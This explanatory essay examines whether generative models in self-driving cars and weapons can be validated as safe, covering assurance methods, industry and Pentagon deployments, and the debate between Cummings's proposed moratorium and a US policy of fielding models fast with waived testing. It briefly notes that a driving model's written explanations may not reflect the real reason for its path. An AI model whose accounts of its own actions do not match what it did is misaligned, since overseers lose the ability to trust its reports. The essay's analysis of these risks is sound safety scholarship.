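# Generative AI in weapons and self-driving cars: can it be shown to be safe?

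## How safety-critical systems are validated, and where generative models now sit in cars and weapons

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from examples to produce new, similar text, images, video or sequences of actions. The most familiar kind runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Car makers now use related models to choose a car's path through traffic. Armed forces use generative models for paperwork and are developing tools more directly involved in the decision to strike. A mistake in these settings can kill. Engineers who build brakes or autopilots have long had to show that a system is safe enough before it enters service, and they have established methods for doing so. Critics hold that nobody can do the same for a generative model, because no existing test can show how often, when or why it will fail. Others reply that the evidence can come from use, or that the model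 need not be trustworthy if the parts around it are.

### The models and the systems they enter

*Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes the two designs used in most current generative models, transformers and diffusion models. A transformer breaks its input into small units called tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image), computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to an example step by step until nothing of it remains, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate output, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by an input such as a caption. The method also works for data other than images, so a model trained on recorded drives can turn noise into a path along a road.

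A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model produces movement, such as a driving path, often with a written explanation. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It takes in video from cameras around the car, a text instruction and a record of the car's recent motion. A transformer generates text giving the causes of the coming manoeuvre, and a diffusion component generates the path as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Because different parts of the model produce the explanation and the path, the two can disagree. NVIDIA reports that extra training of the first Alpamayo model improved their consistency by 37 per cent, but this does not establish whether the text gives the real reason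 for any particular path.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. A mission-critical system is one whose failure defeats the operation it serves, whether or not anyone is hurt. A car's brakes are safety-critical, the software that plans an army's fuel deliveries is usually only mission-critical, and a targeting system is both. Whether a model is safety-critical depends on its use. The same language model can draft a memo at no risk to anyone and later summarise the reports an officer uses to pick a target. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi distinguish models by physical agency. They argue that a model that moves a robot arm or a vehicle needs higher standards than one that acts only in a digital environment, where they expect the harms to be mostly non-physical. This distinction works for cars but fits weapons badly, because a model that only produces a list of proposed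 targets has no physical agency, yet its output can lead to people being killed.

### The chain of assurance

Assurance is the argument and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety. Standards differ between industries, but the steps look much the same in most of them. One example of a safety-critical system is the electronic controller that reads a car's brake pedal and wheel-speed sensors and sets the brake pressure at each wheel.

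Work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways in which the controller could hurt someone, such as failing to brake when the driver presses the pedal, braking hard on a motorway without a command, or braking only the left wheels and making the car spin. For each hazard they judge how bad the outcome would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver could recover. They also work backwards from the hazard to its possible causes, often in a diagram called a fault tree. This method assumes that a team can list what the controller might do and what inputs it might receive, which is possible when the inputs are one pedal position and four wheel speeds, each with a known range.

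Engineers assign each hazard a safety requirement and a tolerable failure rate. A requirement might be that pressing the brake pedal all the way produces full pressure within a fifth of a second. For the most serious hazards, a car maker might allow one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of driving. Road testing alone can hardly confirm such a low rate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this chance must fall to 5 per cent, which requires T ≈ 3/λ. For the car maker's target, that is 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving in one car.

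So engineers calculate the figure. If two sensors each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in that hour is one in 100 million. The multiplication is invalid if a single cause, such as water in a shared connector, can disable both sensors. This is called a common-cause failure. The method also suits software poorly, because software does not wear out. A bug gives the wrong answer whenever the input that triggers it arrives, so its failure rate is how often that input occurs. Standards therefore mostly govern how strictly engineers must work on the code, with stricter requirements for worse hazards.

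The design meets the requirements with a small program, duplicate sensors, a separate circuit that detects a stalled processor, and a safe fallback state, often plain hydraulic braking. Verification then checks the finished system against its written specification. Reviewers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also run tests until each branch of the program has executed, and when a test fails, they can find the faulty line of code.

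Validation checks that the system does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. A controller can meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification leaves out a condition such as gravel. Test drivers therefore take the car onto ice and onto roads that are slippery on only one side. They aim to cover the operational design domain, which is the stated range of roads, weather and speeds in which the system must work. Their results are valid only to the extent that the trials resemble ordinary use. When a learned model is used in conditions that differ from those of its training or testing, engineers call the difference a distribution shift.

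The maker then assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or an independent assessor accepts or rejects it, though in the United States car makers largely certify their own vehicles. The approval covers one version of the software. After a change, engineers must work out which parts of the argument the change undermines and redo them. This is manageable when the change is small and its effects stay local.

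Generative models make every step in this chain harder. Nobody can write down the correct path for every street scene, which is why engineers train a network on examples. Engineers also cannot list every image a camera might deliver. A wrong output arises from billions of parameters together, none of which can be traced to a requirement, and retraining can change all of them. Much of this is true of any large neural network, including the image classifiers that cars have used for years. But a classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, while a generative model can produce any sentence or path. Its outputs can include hallucinations, which are false or unsupported by the input but presented as correct.

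Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York who works on safety-critical systems, argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that if such a model turned spoken instructions into the movements of a car, engineers would have "almost none of the guarantees" on which safety-critical software depends. He also sees weaknesses in the traditional methods. He thinks the probability at the top of a fault tree is often deeply questionable, and that the exercise is valuable for what engineers learn about the system while they do it. The standard that generative models fail to meet is therefore demanding, but it relies on engineers' skill and some uncertain numbers, and falls well short of proof.

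### Three things called non-determinism

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Critics commonly call generative models non-deterministic, a complaint that combines random sampling, rounding differences and sensitivity to small changes in input. These have different causes and remedies.

Random sampling is a design choice. A language model computes a score z for each candidate token and turns the scores into probabilities:

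p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here the operator sets T, the temperature. Software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal; as T approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token every time. A diffusion model gets its randomness from the noise it starts with, so two runs of Alpamayo on the same scene can produce different paths. One of NVIDIA's published accuracy figures for Alpamayo 2 Super, an average error of 0.911 metres on difficult scenes, counts only the best of six sampled paths, although a car can drive only one. Engineers can remove this variation by turning off sampling or by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws.

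Rounding differences are harder to eliminate. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual double-precision format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order can vary with the load on the machine or the type of chip. The discrepancy is normally tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can determine which ranks first, and every later token depends on that one. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation somewhat.

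A neural network can be sensitive to small changes in its input even when no randomness is involved. With sampling off and the arithmetic fixed, it gives the same output for the same image every time. But if the image shifts by a few pixels or a cloud passes, the output may change from "yield" to "proceed". Ordinary software also has sharp thresholds, such as a speed warning that comes on at exactly 50 km/h, but a programmer chose that threshold and can point to it in the code. A network's boundaries lie in a space of millions of pixel values, and nobody has mapped them.

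A fixed network without sampling can therefore be deterministic and still unpredictable. Hash functions, which computers use to fingerprint files, are an extreme case. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but the only way to learn a new file's fingerprint is to compute it. This unpredictability limits what a safety engineer can conclude from a single test. If the braking program passes at two pedal positions and the code has no branch between them, the engineer can infer what happens at every position in between. When a network passes a test, the engineer can draw a firm conclusion only about that input, and needs a statistical argument for anything wider. Turning off sampling does make a failure repeatable, which makes it easier to investigate.

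### On the road

Car makers differ in how much of the driving they hand to a single network. In a modular system, separate parts handle perception, prediction and planning, often with hand-written rules between them. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems.

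The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) says its VLA 2.0 model goes directly from vision to action, skipping the step in which earlier models put the scene into words. XPENG considers it an advantage that the system relies less on detailed maps and rigid rules, but those rules were also the easiest part for an assessor to check. The company states that VLA 2.0 "remains a supervised intelligent driving system", so a person must still watch the road. XPENG has begun testing robotaxis with VLA 2.0 on public roads and planned trial operations for later in 2026.

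Li Auto, another Chinese maker, put its MACH VLA model into mass-produced cars in the first half of 2026. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes one large model that unifies perception, prediction and planning, and presents the product as assisted driving. In the company's 2025 design, according to SMM's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA*, the model output "action tokens", which a diffusion model on the car's own computer turned into a path. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reported that version 2.0 began rolling out to existing cars on 10 September 2026 and was to reach nearly one million users. Such updates are hard to handle in a safety assurance process that approves one fixed version of the software.

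Wayve, a London company, also lets its network drive. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and the ride-hailing firm Uber opened supervised rides to the public in London (Wayve, 2026). The system controls the car while a trained operator sits behind the wheel and can intervene, and the companies had authorisation for 15 vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Wayve's language and video systems have supporting roles. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes LINGO, which narrates the driving and answers questions about it, and GAIA, which generates synthetic video of events too rare or dangerous to film, such as near-collisions.

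Most public information about Tesla's language model comes from press accounts of remarks by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI. The financial news service Futu reports that Tesla's end-to-end network outputs driving instructions along with intermediate results that engineers can inspect, and that a small language reasoning model already runs in version 14 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. In that account, the language model provides explanations while the end-to-end network drives the car.

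Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It trained a vision-language model using Google's Gemini, but the model only advises on driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the model's contributions "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control and limited in spatial awareness. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes are physically clear, the model can signal that the car should take another route.

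Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the car's trajectories to a "generative ML model", and Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show a "generative world decoder" with driving actions among its outputs. Waymo puts a runtime guard between that model and the wheels. A runtime guard is a separate component that checks a model's output while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Waymo's guard checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company describes the guard as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Waymo executive Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that finding, because its rivals sell purely end-to-end systems.

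Outside research trials, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models run in data centres as "teachers" and neither drive nor advise on the road. Developers train smaller "student" models to imitate them, a process called distillation, and put the students into cars. Waymo and Li Auto also distil their driving models. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with Alpamayo-trained students around late 2026 or early 2027. In its August 2026 release announcement, the company also offers the teachers' written explanations as material for safety validation. Those explanations are evidence about the teacher, and the student is a different network that its maker has to test separately.

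### In defence

Public information about military use is fullest for the United States, and it thins out as the work gets closer to a weapon.

The Pentagon uses generative AI widely for office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel were users, and that about half a million of those used generative AI nearly every day. A headline published a day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), gave a higher figure, so the two counts must measure different things or one is wrong. Staff have used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Its version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified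 information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). Mistakes in this work can embarrass or mislead people, but they do not normally injure anyone.

Much less is public about intelligence summaries. The official Harper quotes said the department would extend the newest commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks, where intelligence analysts could use them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists two intelligence projects, but neither description mentions machine-written summaries. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence.

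Target nomination is the step at which someone proposes an object for attack. The best-known system near this step is Maven, which dates from 2017 and which US forces used in their campaign against Iran. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, Harper reported in September. This kind of detection is recognition, in which software labels objects in a picture. A language model that ranks the detections or drafts a case for striking one of the objects does a different job and can go wrong in different ways, for example by citing a report that does not exist.

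The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's Agent Network project develops AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps with little prompting, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. The office describes the project as development and experimentation, which does not show that commanders already rely on such agents. It is also unclear from the phrase "decision support" how much an agent would do before a person looked at its work.

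Less is known about direct weapon control than about any other use. The military applications that GAO examined, from the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, include automatic target recognition, but such software need not contain a generative model. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also runs Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI-enabled equipment. Its entry shows a drone swarm but does not specify what kind of model would fly the drones, or whether any model could release a weapon without a human order.

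## The view that generative models must stay out until their errors can be predicted

Some engineers think no generative model should be in a weapon yet. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, makes the fullest case. She flew fighters for the US Navy and later advised the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), her position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether the model runs on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical sites for testing. She applies the same principle to every safety-critical system, including those that cause injury or death only indirectly, so it would also cover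 cars and tools that only propose targets.

### Four levels of reasoning

The argument starts with the reasoning an autonomous machine needs, which Cummings divides into four levels. Each level builds on the one below and involves more uncertainty. Skill is automatic control, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight. Rule-based reasoning applies a stored procedure to a matching situation, such as staying inside a set area and taking pictures. When no rule fits, the machine needs knowledge-based reasoning, which means forming its own plan from incomplete information. In 2023 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet flew close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and time delays kept its remote operators from stepping in. With knowledge-based reasoning, it could have changed course, height or speed.

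The top level, expertise, is for decisions with no obvious answer and many unknown facts. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English saying it was a baby milk factory. The Americans called the sign a ruse and said the plant made biological weapons. Anyone deciding whether to strike had to consider whether the plant had ever made either product, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

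In Cummings's account, conventional software and narrow machine learning handle skills and rules well enough for routine drone flights. No drone can yet do what the two upper levels require, which is why people supervise drones remotely. Some developers want to use a language model for those levels, because its text reads as if someone had reasoned it out. She thinks this makes the problem worse. The upper levels are hard because reliable information is scarce, and a model that invents some of its output adds to the uncertainty.

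This is a good reason not to take fluent text as evidence that a machine is fit for targeting. But the framework has no test for telling which level a machine has reached. The factory example also supports both sides, since human experts made that decision and people still argue over whether the target was legitimate.

### A chart of risk and a table of years

Cummings next places AI applications on a chart, using her own judgement rather than measurements. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood of severe injury or death if the system does not work as intended. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, which she defines by how likely the system is to give different answers to the same input. Robot vacuum cleaners are along the bottom, whether they follow fixed lines or wander at random, because they are small and slow. A smart home device is higher up because it could overheat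 and start a fire. Software that judges people's emotions straddles the middle because it is harmless in an email checker but dangerous in a therapy chatbot. Self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are near the top right corner, and generative AI in weapons is in the corner itself.

She also compares how many years three technologies had spent in development and in use by 2025.

| Technology | Military development | Military use | Commercial development | Commercial use |
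|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 30 | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Self-driving cars | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Generative AI | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Engineers rate a technology's readiness on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (ready for operation). Cummings argues that drones went through the middle of this scale, where testers learn how a system fails, during three decades of military work, and that armed forces could absorb the losses from early crashes. Self-driving cars had only four years of military contests, and generative AI had no military phase. She concludes that nobody tested either technology exhaustively and that the public now bears the risk of testing the cars.

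She says Waymo started limited commercial service in 2015, six years after Google began its research. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dates Waymo's first publicly accessible robotaxi service to 2020, which would make the gap eleven years. Calendar time is also a poor measure of testing, because a fleet of a thousand cars gathers experience much faster than a single prototype.

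### Evidence from San Francisco

No public data show how generative AI performs in weapons, so Cummings turns to self-driving cars, whose operators must report their crashes to the federal government. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts the crashes into four groups:

- Possible false detections account for 50 per cent. The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle behind runs into it. Engineers call this phantom braking.
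- Unexpected actions by others account for 33 per cent.
- Missed detections account for 10 per cent. Waymo cars, for example, have run into poles, gates and flooded roads.
- Planning errors account for 7 per cent. The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre, for instance around a cyclist.

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smallest groups. The other two, which cover five crashes in six, emerged after the cars were on public roads. This is her best evidence that such failures are hard to foresee, because well-funded engineering teams did not expect the most common ones.

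The NeurIPS paper gives a lower figure for false detections. It puts missed detections at about 10 per cent and says that false ones caused twice as many crashes, which would be about 20 per cent. Both papers cite *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a 2024 study by Cummings and Ben Bauchwitz of more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California over two years. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported the study's results as about half for nonexistent objects, 10 per cent for missed ones and nearly a third for unexpected actions. These results match the Geneva paper, so the NeurIPS figure is probably a mistake.

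Even the 50 per cent figure is uncertain. Land Line also reported that in nearly half of the crashes another vehicle had hit the self-driving car from behind. Because the two shares are so close, the researchers may have inferred many of the phantom obstacles from rear-end collisions. But a car can be hit from behind without having braked for a phantom obstacle. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles, and in 429 of them the automated vehicle had already stopped, perhaps at a red light.

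A type of crash can also make up a high share of all crashes without having a high rate per mile. Cummings contrasts her 50 per cent with a figure of about 30 per cent for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Being rear-ended in a two-vehicle crash accounted for 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 11 per cent of the human drivers', but the rate per million miles was 0.26 for Waymo and 0.43 for human drivers. Waymo's share was larger because it had so few crashes of other kinds. The comparison is based on only 13 Waymo crashes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no real difference. It also does not cover Cruise or Zoox, because only Waymo published enough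 mileage data.

One such failure occurred in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two rigid sections joined by a flexible middle. Many experts had thought this nearly impossible for a car with lidar, a laser range-finder. The lidar had detected the bus correctly. According to Cruise's explanation, which Cummings relates in an earlier IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a faulty model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the lidar data.

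On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and she fell underneath. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She spent almost a year in hospital. Cummings writes that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance and had sped up as it approached the spot. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but it had no sensor for objects underneath, and the software did not track her once she was out of view. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, attributes part of the upheaval that followed to the company's mishandling of the aftermath. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, closed Cruise in December 2024, after a settlement of roughly $10 million with the victim and a fine from California regulators, according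 to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

Both crashes surprised their engineers, but people could identify the causes afterwards. Cummings attributes the dragging to a general weakness of computer vision, which she says has no memory. But engineers can write software that tracks an object after it leaves the camera's view. They could also have required the car to stay where it was after hitting a person, and a traditional hazard analysis might well have produced that requirement. The pedestrian case therefore supports doing traditional hazard analysis properly at least as much as it supports waiting until someone can predict hallucinations.

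### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Cummings does not say how accurately researchers must predict hallucinations before the moratorium can end. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, think missing thresholds of this kind are the central problem with military AI. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should measure a risk and a democratic society should then decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

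Such decisions eventually reach engineers as numerical targets. One common scale has four safety integrity levels. A protective function may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed at level 1, and between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent at level 4.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped these thresholds, a practice they call "safety revisionism". A traditional safety case is an argument that a system meets a threshold set beforehand, but they say that in Google DeepMind's safety framework the safety case helps to set the threshold. AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean prompting a model until it produces harmful output, whereas in cybersecurity it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond. The companies have also replaced tests for a particular use with general benchmarks.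 Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. An official who sees the familiar words may believe that a model complies with military safety standards when it does not.

They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used generative models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. The results may then have entered other systems that recommended targets. A mistranslation could affect every later step, including the estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

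The criticism is strongest when a defence ministry accepts a company's general evaluation as evidence that a targeting tool is safe. It is weaker against the companies' own frameworks, which mostly address a different danger, that a powerful model could help cause a catastrophe. The history is also more complicated than the two researchers suggest, since an engineer proposed the nuclear limit they quote. They want generative models to meet the thresholds that apply to other defence systems, not to be banned outright, so a developer who could show that a model met those thresholds would have answered the objection.

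### Whether a moratorium is practical

Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shares most of Cummings's worries but proposes a different remedy. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) sees why the technology could appeal to armed forces. A model that can interpret a whole scene might help a weapon distinguish civilians from combatants. It might also take spoken orders or change its plan when conditions change. Each ability could fail in its own way. The model could mistake a civilian for a target, misinterpret an order and send the weapon into territory its commander meant it to avoid, or fail to recognise a surrender in a language it handles badly. Boulanin adds that there is no formal method for evaluating such a model's reliability, and that tests cannot cover every situation it will meet.

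He then considers whether to accept the risk, avoid it or reduce it. He dismisses accepting it. He grants that avoiding it, by pausing until proper evaluation methods exist, is arguably reasonable, but he expects the United States, China and Russia to refuse, or to doubt each other's word if they agreed. That leaves reducing the risk, which he says armed forces should do by defining each use narrowly, limiting the targets a weapon may engage and the area and time in which it operates, and validating it again after every significant update.

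One measure on Boulanin's list comes close to a moratorium. Under it, armed forces should not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and control as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. If Boulanin is right that nobody can properly evaluate a generative model's reliability, this condition already excludes many uses, case by case. He objects to a general pause because of how he expects the great powers to behave. That objection gives a country no reason to field a model that fails that country's own tests, and he notes that armed forces have usually refused weapons without guarantees of reliability.

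By February 2026 Cummings was closer to this position. The Geneva paper recommends "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans" for AI in weapons. Cummings reasons that a ban is impractical because the same AI can run a smart home device or plan an aircraft's path. In the IEEE Spectrum essay she had gone further and called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause. These statements are compatible with the NeurIPS paper if only generative models are to stay out of weapons, and the Geneva paper still calls them "highly unsuitable" for that use. But her argument against a ban applies to generative models too, since the same language model can draft a memo or rank targets. The argument is also weak, because a treaty can prohibit one use of a technology and allow others, as with chlorine, which is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon.

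### Ability and predictability

Much of the NeurIPS paper concerns what generative models cannot do, and that part is now out of date. Cummings cites experiments in which GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, planned successfully without significant human help in only about 12 per cent of attempts. In another experiment, it found a correct route 10.3 per cent of the time, or 14.7 per cent when researchers had it visualise the grid. She also considered it well established that such models struggle with mathematics. Because she did not count preprints as published research, her evidence lagged behind the models of 2025. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score. Her claim about mathematics is therefore no longer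 true, and the planning results come from a model several generations old.

Her conclusion can stand without them if it rests on predictability. Suppose a model works in several kinds of conditions, such as tunnels, rain and open road. Each condition c makes up a share w_c of its use and has an error rate e_c. The overall error rate is then

E = Σ_c w_c e_c

A more capable model has a lower E, but safety engineers also need to know the separate values of e_c. Suppose two driving models each make one serious error per 1,000 decisions, and so would get the same score on a benchmark. All of the first model's errors happen in tunnels, which account for 1 per cent of its decisions, so it fails there one time in ten. Its operator can prevent these errors by keeping it out of tunnels. The second model's errors occur in situations that nobody has managed to describe, so no restriction on its use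 will remove them.

Cummings asks for something close to this. She accepts that nobody can eliminate hallucinations and wants researchers to find the conditions that make them more likely. If shadows in tunnels caused them, for example, brighter headlights might help.

It can be harder to show that a more capable model is safe, because rarer errors take longer to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model errs no more than once in 10,000 decisions, testers need about 30,000 representative decisions without an error. A car fleet can collect that many, but an air force can hardly stage 30,000 realistic strike decisions, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests left out.

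### Phantom obstacles, invented text and randomness

Cummings uses the word "hallucination" both for a self-driving car detecting an obstacle that isn't there and for a language model making something up, and she treats the two as the same problem. Her evidence from car crashes between 2021 and 2023 is relevant to generative AI only if this comparison holds, because she writes that self-driving cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now". Waymo has since described the part of its software that produces the car's path as generative, but her crash figures mostly concern errors of perception.

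The two kinds of error arise differently. An object detector starts with sensor readings of an actual street and estimates the probability p that something is in the way. Engineers choose how high p must be before the car brakes. If missing a real obstacle has a cost C_m and braking for nothing has a cost C_f, braking is the better choice whenever

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is in the way exceeds 1 per cent. Even if the detector's probabilities were exactly right, this caution would cause some needless stops, known as phantom braking, which engineers can reduce by accepting more missed detections. Developers can train a language model to decline doubtful questions, but they have less direct control over whether it invents a source.

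The bus crash is a closer parallel to invented text, although Cummings counts it as a missed detection, because a model's prediction of how the world should look replaced the sensor's measurements. For both cars and chatbots, nobody can list beforehand all the inputs that will cause an error. That similarity is enough to support an argument about predictability, but it gives no reason to expect the crash percentages to apply to language models.

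She writes, mistakenly, that neural networks are non-deterministic and give a different output every time they run, even with the same input. That variation comes from sampling and rounding, and engineers can remove both. The input changes in both of her examples in IEEE Spectrum, where a car behaves differently at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle, and a chatbot gives a different reply when the user reorders the words.

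The mistake affects Cummings's chart. An engineer could move a generative weapon away from the dangerous corner by turning off sampling, but its errors would be no easier to predict. Randomness also doesn't have to prevent planning. A casino can't predict the next roll of a die, but it can calculate its losses over a year quite accurately. Cummings mentions that estimates of uncertainty could replace determinism on the horizontal axis, which would make the chart fit her argument much better.

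### What can be said against waiting

Nobody can predict when a tired driver or a frightened soldier will make a mistake, yet societies let people drive and carry weapons on the basis of training, tests and past conduct. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. Human drivers also mostly make their mistakes independently, whereas thousands of vehicles may run the same network, so a scene that causes an error in one can cause the same error in all of them. These differences are good reasons to demand more evidence from machines than from people, but they do not show that the evidence must include a prediction of individual errors.

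A moratorium could also delay the knowledge needed to lift it. Cummings acknowledges this, writing that neural networks in safety-critical settings cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and that nobody knew how common phantom braking was until cars on the road produced the data. She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing, including physical ranges where developers can stage rare events under controlled conditions. But a range mostly tests for problems that someone has thought of, and she reports that developers had not anticipated the most common crash types in San Francisco.

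The harm done by waiting also depends on the use. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If cars with generative path planners keep up that record, a ban covering every safety-critical system would take them off the road and leave more driving to humans, who crash more often. Cummings objects that such cars still depend on remote human help, but the crash figures already reflect that help. Weapons have no comparable public record. Armed forces rarely publish their errors, and investigators often cannot establish afterwards whether a target was what the attacker believed it to be. Cummings's case for keeping generative models out is therefore much stronger for weapons than for cars.

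## The view that armed forces should field the models now and learn from use

The leaders of the US military hold nearly the opposite view to Cummings. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out their position on 9 January in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means training a model to follow people's intentions reliably. Hegseth is therefore asking the department to use models that will sometimes do things nobody wanted, and to improve them along the way.

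### What the strategy changes

In the most concrete change, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with vendors to get their latest models to the force within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for future purchases. His reason is that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

He also targeted the rules that delay the use of models. A Barrier Removal Board, which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering convenes every month, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including tests that the department imposed on itself. Hegseth's "blockers" include data sharing, hiring, contracting, the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network, and "test and evaluation and certification". He said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks,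 not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth worries about the weeks it would take to run the test whose absence concerns Cummings.

Much of the testing moves into the field. Hegseth wants units to receive a model, send back comments "within days not years" and get updates faster than the enemy can adapt. One of his priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is also meant to speed up simulation. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office measures how fast the priority projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage and mission effect largely decide which projects keep their funding. None of these measures is an error rate, although officials could count errors under mission effect. Commanders have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps,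 because exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a review of their resources.

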